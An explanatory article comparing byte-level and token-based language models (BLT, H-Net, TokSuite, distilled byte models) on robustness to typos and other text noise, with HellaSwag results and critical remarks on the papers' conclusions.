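Instead of cleaning text before a model reads it, a developer can change how the model represents text or what it learns from. A byte-level model directly receives the correct letters that remain in a misspelled word, while a token-based model doesn't but can learn from enough examples that "teh" means "the".

A model may tolerate damaged text because of how it represents text or because it trained on noisy examples, and the two causes are easy to confuse. A new byte-level model may beat an older token-based one on messy text only because it trained on more typos. To test the representation fairly, researchers need to give both models the same training text and the same amount of computation. They can test noisy training fairly by comparing copies of one model trained with and without the noise.

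### How byte-level models group letters

The simplest byte-level model treats every byte as a token. It needs no tokenizer, but it is slow. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so a model that runs all its layers on every byte takes more than four times as many steps as Llama 3 to process the same text. Recent designs use small networks to combine bytes into groups and run the large main model only once per group.

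Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, presented a model, BLT for short, that groups bytes by how predictable they are:

1. A small language model estimates the probability p(v) of each of the 256 possible values v of the next byte. Its uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), which is 0 if it is certain and 0.69 if two values are equally likely.
2. A new group, or patch, starts at a byte where H is above a threshold or, in the largest model, where H rises sharply. In "George R.R. Martin", the G forms one patch and the remaining letters form another, because the name is easy to predict after "Ge".
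3. An encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector. It starts from a vector for each byte, to which it adds vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end there.
4. The main model processes the patch vectors, and a small decoder uses the result to predict the next bytes one at a time.

H-Net, which Hwang and colleagues introduced in July 2025, has no separate model to decide where to cut. It learns the boundaries while it learns to predict text. Its encoder gives each byte a vector, from which the model computes a query q and a key k. It then compares the query of each byte with the key of the byte before:

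p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k))

If the two vectors point in similar directions, p is near 0 and the group continues. If p is at least 0.5, a new group starts, and only the vector at that boundary goes to the main model. When p is close to 0.5, the model blends the group's output with that of the previous group, so an uncertain boundary does less harm. An extra training penalty keeps the groups near a target length. Without it, the model could start a new group at every byte and save no computation. H-Net can also repeat the process, combining letters into small groups and those groups into larger ones.

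### One wrong letter

If someone types "worpd" for "world", the example tokenizer from earlier replaces one familiar token with "wor", "p" and "d". BLT receives five bytes either way, and four of them are unchanged.

The wrong letter also changes the strings that BLT adds to each byte's vector, but only those that contain it. The strings ending at the w, o and r stay the same. The longest strings have eight bytes, so the typo can change the starting vectors of only the p and the next seven bytes.

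The typo may also change the grouping. The small model predicts the fourth letter from "wor" alone, so the typo can't affect whether a patch starts there. But its next prediction is probably less certain after "worp" than after "worl", so an extra patch may start at the d. H-Net also processes text from left to right, so the typo doesn't change its encoder's vectors for w, o and r.

A typo usually changes only the tokens of the misspelled word, so the damage doesn't spread much further in a token-based model's input than in a byte-based model's. Bytes keep more of the damaged word in a familiar form, but the model still has to learn from its training text that "worpd" probably means "world".

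### Five kinds of noise

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on the scene endings of HellaSwag with five kinds of noise:

- AntSpeak turns "world" into "W O R L D".
- Drop deletes 10% of all characters, so about two in five five-letter words lose at least one letter.
- RandomCase makes half of the characters uppercase at random, as in "wOrLd".
- Repeat repeats 20% of the characters up to four times, as in "worrrld".
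- UpperCase writes everything in capitals.

The baseline had Llama 3's design and tokenizer and was trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. Hwang and colleagues later tested H-Net and a token-based model, also matched for training text and computation, on the same kinds of noise. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would get 25%. Llama 3.1 is the released version, trained on 16 times as much text as BLT.

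| Noise | Llama 3 design, 8B | BLT, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Token-based, 1.3B | H-Net, 1.6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| AntSpeak | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| Drop | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| RandomCase | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Repeat | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| UpperCase | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% | 43.0% | 61.7% |
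| Average with noise | 56.9% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 40.9% |

The BLT paper lists BLT's average as 64.3%, but BLT's five scores average 65.1%. The higher figure also fits the paper's claim of an eight-point advantage over the matched baseline.

That advantage is good evidence that the design helps, since the two models were almost equally accurate on clean text. The two models weren't perfectly matched, though. When Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT, they lowered its threshold for starting a patch, which improved its scores but made it take more steps. Hwang and colleagues also point out that BLT needs about 3 billion extra parameters for its table of letter strings.

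However, Llama 3.1, which reads tokens, did nearly as well as BLT on noisy text. Its lead over the matched Llama 3 model was 90% as large as BLT's. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't easily give a model BLT's byte-level awareness. Their results support this for spelling tasks, where BLT spelled out words correctly 99.9% of the time and the matched Llama 3 model 1.1%, but not for reading noisy text.

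Even the spelling scores may exaggerate the gap. Llama 3.1 scored 0.0% when asked which of two words was spelled more like a third. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form.

About four fifths of H-Net's average 8.6-point lead over its baseline comes from RandomCase and UpperCase, which change letter case. H-Net led by only 4.0 points when letters were deleted, and it did slightly worse than the baseline on AntSpeak. A version of H-Net that cut text at spaces averaged 39.8% with noise, while one with a single level of learned cuts averaged 38.6%. The benefit therefore seems to come more from reading bytes and from the rest of the network than from learning where to cut.

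In the HellaSwag test, the researchers damaged the scene, the endings or both, and the model's answer was the ending it gave the highest probability. When the endings are damaged, the score depends on the model's ability to predict damaged text as well as read it, and a chatbot seldom has to write such text.

### Adaptive chunking

The target length of H-Net's groups is a fixed setting. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) raised the target from 5 bytes per group to 6.5 in the later part of training, so that the model could learn fine detail before it had to compress more. Their largest adaptive model averaged 31.6% on noisy HellaSwag, against 30.8% for an H-Net with a fixed target and 27.7% for a token-based model.

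These results are weak evidence for the adaptive schedule. All three averages are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and in a smaller test the adaptive model led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The token-based model also scored 49.0% on clean text, about six points less than the other two, so its lower score on noisy text is partly due to it being a weaker model.

Hwang and colleagues' H-Net with one level of grouping, which had about the same size and target, averaged 38.6% with the same five types of noise. The difference between the two laboratories' results is nearly ten times the gain from adaptive chunking.

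### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

BLT and H-Net differ from ordinary models in more than their input, whereas the fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained for TokSuite differ only in their tokenizers. All fourteen learned from the same collection of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text, and models whose tokenizers share a token, such as "dog", started training with the same vector for it.

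The models that used the ByT5 and TokenMonster tokenizers were the most robust overall. ByT5 uses a byte vocabulary with only 259 entries. TokenMonster produces ordinary multi-letter tokens, but it looks ahead and can revise where it splits the text. The TokenMonster model's result shows that a model can be comparatively robust without reading bytes.

Splitting text into bytes helped little with stylised letters such as "𝐰𝐨𝐫𝐥𝐝". The model with ByT5's tokenizer lost more than half of its accuracy on them because they share no bytes with plain letters. Typing and spelling noise did more harm in the other four languages than in English, and all the tokenizers had trouble with technical notation.

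TokSuite trained each model on the same number of tokens, about 100 billion, so the amount of text varied with the tokenizer. The model with ByT5's tokenizer was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with Gemma 2's on 471. Altıntaş and colleagues fixed the number of tokens because equal amounts of text would have required many more training steps for some models than for others. The ByT5 model's robustness is more impressive because it had less text from which to learn common misspellings.

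Altıntaş and colleagues also conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size or length of training. That may be true of the models they trained, but it doesn't hold in general. Llama 3.1 uses the same tokenizer as BLT's baseline but had much more training, and it scored 7.4 points higher than the baseline on noisy HellaSwag.

### Converting a token-based model

Training a large byte-level model from scratch is expensive. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) instead converts Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B into models built like H-Net, using each original model as the teacher.

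In the first stage, the new encoder learned to turn the bytes of each token into the teacher's vector for that token. The whole model then learned to match the teacher's predictions, and finally to split the text where the teacher's tokenizer would. The model now read bytes but still wrote tokens. In the second stage, the researchers replaced its output layer so that it also wrote bytes, and trained it further on ordinary web text.

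| Model | Clean | Average with noise | Robustness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 73.8% | 54.1% | 60 |
| After stage 1 | 72.9% | 53.3% | 59 |
| After stage 2 | 71.2% | 50.6% | 55 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 73.6% | 58.2% | 68 |
| After stage 1 | 72.5% | 56.3% | 66 |
| After stage 2 | 69.7% | 48.9% | 53 |

Neither conversion made the model more robust overall, so reading bytes isn't enough by itself. A likely reason is that the converted models learned to imitate the old tokens. Bao and colleagues found that the converted Llama almost always ended a group just before a space. AntSpeak puts a space after every letter, so the model ends a group after each one. When Drop removes a space, the model may miss the boundary between two words.

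The researchers suggest that the further training in stage 2 makes the boundaries more fragile, but their intermediate results for Llama suggest that the new output layer is responsible instead. The average with noise fell from 53.3% to 47.5% after they trained only the new output parts, then recovered to 50.6% after they trained the whole model.

Bao and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the model's dependence on spaces. Training it on text with all spaces removed raised its accuracy under Drop from 52.3% to 54.0%, but didn't improve the other four scores. Penalising cuts at spaces lowered accuracy with every kind of noise, but lowered clean accuracy even more, to 58.5%, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy narrowed from 19.6 to 14.5 points. They still describe this version as effectively noise-invariant.

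### Training on noisy text

Developers can add noise to training text without changing the architecture. They damage a copy of each example, keep the right answer, and train the model to give that answer anyway. Bao and colleagues did this with HellaSwag's training questions, going through them ten times. They compared the original Llama-3.2-3B with the stage 1 version that reads bytes:

| Noise in the test | Tokens, before | Tokens, after | Bytes, before | Bytes, after |
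| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.8% | 71.9% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| AntSpeak | 46.6% | 46.6% | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| Drop | 52.0% | 59.3% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| RandomCase | 53.8% | 57.6% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| Repeat | 49.1% | 58.6% | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| UpperCase | 69.1% | 64.1% | 64.8% | 67.7% |
| Average with noise | 54.1% | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.0% |

Both models improved, and the byte-level one ended 1.7 points ahead. All of that lead came from AntSpeak, one of the five kinds of noise. On the other four, the token-based model averaged 59.9% and the byte-level one 59.7%. The token-based model did slightly better with deleted letters, where one might expect bytes to help most.

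Bao and colleagues attribute the token-based model's failure to improve on AntSpeak to a hard limit set by its fixed vocabulary. But other token-based models do much better on it. Qwen3-4B scored 59.9% without any noise training, and Llama 3.1 scored 61.3%. So a fixed vocabulary may make spaced-out letters harder to learn, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning them.

The noise training lowered the token-based model's score on clean questions by 1.9 points and raised the byte-level model's by 0.7. Some of the improvement in both models may come from training on HellaSwag questions, with or without noise. Training a third copy of each model on the clean questions for the same time would show how much.

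The models were trained and tested on the same kinds of noise, so these gains don't show how they would handle a new kind. In the experiment with removed spaces, the benefit carried over to one new kind, Drop, which also deletes some spaces, but not to repeated letters or changes in case. In the token edit-distance study, training on character noise barely changed how models responded to missing words. A developer who trains a model on keyboard errors therefore can't assume that it will cope with look-alike characters. They could check by leaving one kind of damage out of training and testing the model on it.

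### Random token splits during training

Another method varies how correctly spelled words are split into tokens. During training, the tokenizer skips each merge with a small probability, so the model sometimes receives "world" as "wor" and "ld". The model can then learn that "wor" often begins "world". This might help when a typo produces "wor", "p" and "d", but the method doesn't train the model to ignore wrong letters.

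Ghosh and Jyothi's fine-tuning experiment gives little support for random splits, since most of the gain came from extra training on the questions. They tested on correctly spelled text and used random splits only during fine-tuning. Random splits throughout pretraining might help more, because the model would train on each word in many forms while still learning its meaning.

### Do bytes solve the problem?

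Reading text as bytes preserves the letters that remain after damage but doesn't restore the missing ones. "Wold" has no r whether a model reads it as one token or four bytes. When Drop deleted a tenth of the characters, BLT's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 58.2%, a loss of about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

Invisible characters pose a different problem because they lengthen the input. Adding one random selector after each of the 16 characters in "He has two dogs." makes it about five times as long in bytes. BLT groups bytes into patches so that its main model has less to process, but this depends on predictable bytes, and the last byte of a random selector is very hard to predict. BLT would therefore probably start a new patch at almost every selector, leaving the main model with at least 16 patches instead of about four and removing much of the saving. None of the five HellaSwag noises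 includes invisible characters, so those scores don't show whether BLT or H-Net would learn to ignore them.

The tested models are also small. BLT has 8 billion parameters, the converted models 3 or 4 billion, and H-Net at most 1.6 billion in the noise tests. They are base models tested on choosing among fixed endings, so their scores are weak evidence of how a byte-level chatbot would handle a badly typed request.

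Large token-based models already cope with much of this damage. DeepSeek-Reasoner handles fully scrambled arithmetic problems almost as well as clean ones, and typos reduce Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy only slightly. Processing bytes instead of tokens might still improve such models, particularly in languages that tokenizers split poorly. When translating undamaged text from Bengali to English, for instance, BLT scored 12.7 on a standard measure of translation quality, while its token-based counterpart scored 4.7.
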